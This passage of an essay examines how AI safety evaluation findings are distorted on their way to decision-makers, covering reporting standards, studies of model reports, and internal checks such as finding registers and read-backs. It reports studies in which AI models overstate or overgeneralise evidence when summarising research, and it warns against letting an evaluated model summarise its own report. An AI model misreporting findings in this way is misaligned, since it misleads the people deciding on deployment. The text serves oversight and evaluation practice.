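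Giving the critical claims extra weight wouldn't fully solve this, because enough minor claims could still make up for a missing critical one. A better rule is to send back any summary that omits a critical claim, whatever its total. If the evaluator had marked claims 2 and 10 as critical, both summaries would fail. Adding the attack code to the long one and the retest to the short one would fix them in a minute each.

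Delay needs its own entry, because even a perfect summary is no use to a committee that has already decided.

People will disagree about some of the marks. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), two people rated how far 73 claims overstated their evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. People checking AI findings will probably disagree much more often about whether a claim was kept or slightly weakened than about whether it is there at all.

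Anyone inside the company who has both texts can do this check. Outsiders can do it only when both versions are public, as with AISI's and OpenAI's accounts of Astra. Otherwise they have to rely on narrower assurances, such as METR's redaction summary statement.

### What reporting standards make checkable

Two documents are much easier to compare when they cover the same items, and a form with a required section on limitations would make a missing caveat visible.

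*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting evaluations, with nine headings. Six cover who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The other three cover the evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models from October 2023 to February 2025, giving each heading 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

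The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15). All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on that last heading, so evaluators were no more open about it than companies were. Reports have changed since then, and METR, for example, now describes the terms it accepted.

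A high score doesn't mean a report is accurate. Staufer and colleagues gave full marks for openly explaining that nobody had reviewed the work. A company could fill in every heading and still misstate the finding, so a template makes the claim-by-claim comparison easier but can't replace it.

STREAM is a more detailed standard, with 28 criteria for how companies report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Two of them directly concern how findings are passed on: how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what they meant. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently,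 the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies could object before publication.

Different criteria applied to different tests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. METR couldn't get that information from OpenAI about gpt-oss either.

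Two examples from the comparison show how accurate numbers can mislead:

- **The format of a test.** OpenAI gave o3 and its earlier model o1 a virology test by SecureBio, in a version with one right answer per question. Both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. In the harder version that SecureBio recommends, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.
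- **The choice of comparison.** Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models, and readers could see that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the rest, though on the virology test the experts had taken the harder version.

The sample is small and old, and the authors chose companies that were already fairly open. They also thought that model reports were becoming more detailed. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer and much larger survey, suggests that developers still leave out a lot. It covers 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the developers' contained none. Some of the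 data come from public leaderboards, so the survey may have failed to collect a few of the missing details.

### Summaries written by AI

An employee with a sixty-page report and little time may ask an AI model to summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broader if it did any of three things:

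- applied a result about particular subjects to a whole category
- moved a result from the past tense to the present
- turned a description into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did much better, and their summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries of medical articles than in summaries experts had written for doctors. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

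A change of tense can turn a limited safety finding into a general reassurance. For example, an evaluator might report that a model "did not hide its abilities in our tests", and the summary might say that the model "does not hide its abilities".

Those results are out of date, since the newest models in the study were from early 2025. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues tested current systems on writing a report from many sources. They used an AI judge to score how far each claim went beyond the evidence in its sources. The judge flagged material overstatement in 23% to 32% of claims by two GPT-5.6 models, about 45% to 60% by Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% by Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be a good deal lower, because a human rater agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of overstatement. Summarizing a single report is also easier than writing one from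 many sources.

One likely cause is that the systems rarely read their sources in full. One of the GPT-5.6 models opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. The share of claims that were materially overstated fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT model and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving them only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

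So staff who use AI to summarise findings should give it the evaluator's full report instead of a colleague's summary, and tell it to preserve limits and uncertainty. They should still check the AI's summary claim by claim. Another model could help by searching the report for qualifications that the summary lacks, which is partly how Singha Roy and colleagues found overstatements. Staff would be unwise to have Lapwing summarise the report on itself.

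### Checks inside the company

Four checks could catch a damaged finding before the decision: keeping a register of findings, attaching the original, having the evaluator review the summary, and having the decision-maker restate the finding. Researchers have studied checks similar to the first two. The last two are proposals for AI companies, based on practice elsewhere.

A company can keep a numbered register of findings, in which each finding has an owner and a date by which the owner must resolve it. The closest tested practice is the registration of drug trials. The FDA knew about vilazodone's five unpublished trials because the company had to register them before anyone knew the results. An AI company should likewise assign a number when it commissions a test. If the board then sees findings 14 and 16, it can ask what happened to 15. This removes the doubt about whether a result exists,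 which is what lets companies hide bad results in Dye's model. The register shouldn't belong to the team whose work it covers, or it could fail in the same way as NASA's anomaly reports. To close a finding, the owner should need either the evaluator's agreement that the problem is fixed or an executive's signed decision to accept the risk.

**Companies can attach the original report to every summary.** This takes almost no effort and lets any reader check a doubtful sentence. It should also make the writer more careful. But the experiment with AI writers suggests that access to the source does little unless somebody uses it, and most executives won't read sixty pages. The evaluator's list of critical claims should therefore be on the first page of the attachment.

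**The evaluator reviews the summary before the decision.** Jonathan Swift did this for the Post Office chairman's letter to the minister, but there is no sign that anyone asked him to check the speaking notes for the board. The rule would therefore have to cover spoken briefings too. The evaluator should be able to correct statements about its own finding, but not veto the company's arguments about what to do. A limit of one working day would keep the review from delaying the decision. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may let a mild distortion pass, which is a reason for someone else to do the claim-by-claim check as well.

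**The decision-maker restates the finding to the evaluator.** Pilots read instructions back to air traffic control for the same reason, so that the controller can correct mistakes. An executive could spend ten minutes telling the Lapwing evaluator what she thinks it found and what it advises. If she says, "You got past the safeguards, but monitoring would stop a real attacker," the evaluator can reply that it never tested monitoring. Of these checks, only this one would reveal that she had misunderstood an accurate summary. It might also have helped before the Challenger launch. If Arnold Aldrich had repeated back what he thought Rockwell's managers meant by their warning about ice, they could have corrected him.

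Having an executive restate a finding takes up senior people's time, so a company would have to reserve this for critical findings. It also can't make her follow the evaluator's advice. But if the minutes record her restatement and the evaluator's reply, anyone who reads them later can tell whether she misunderstood the finding or understood it and overruled it.
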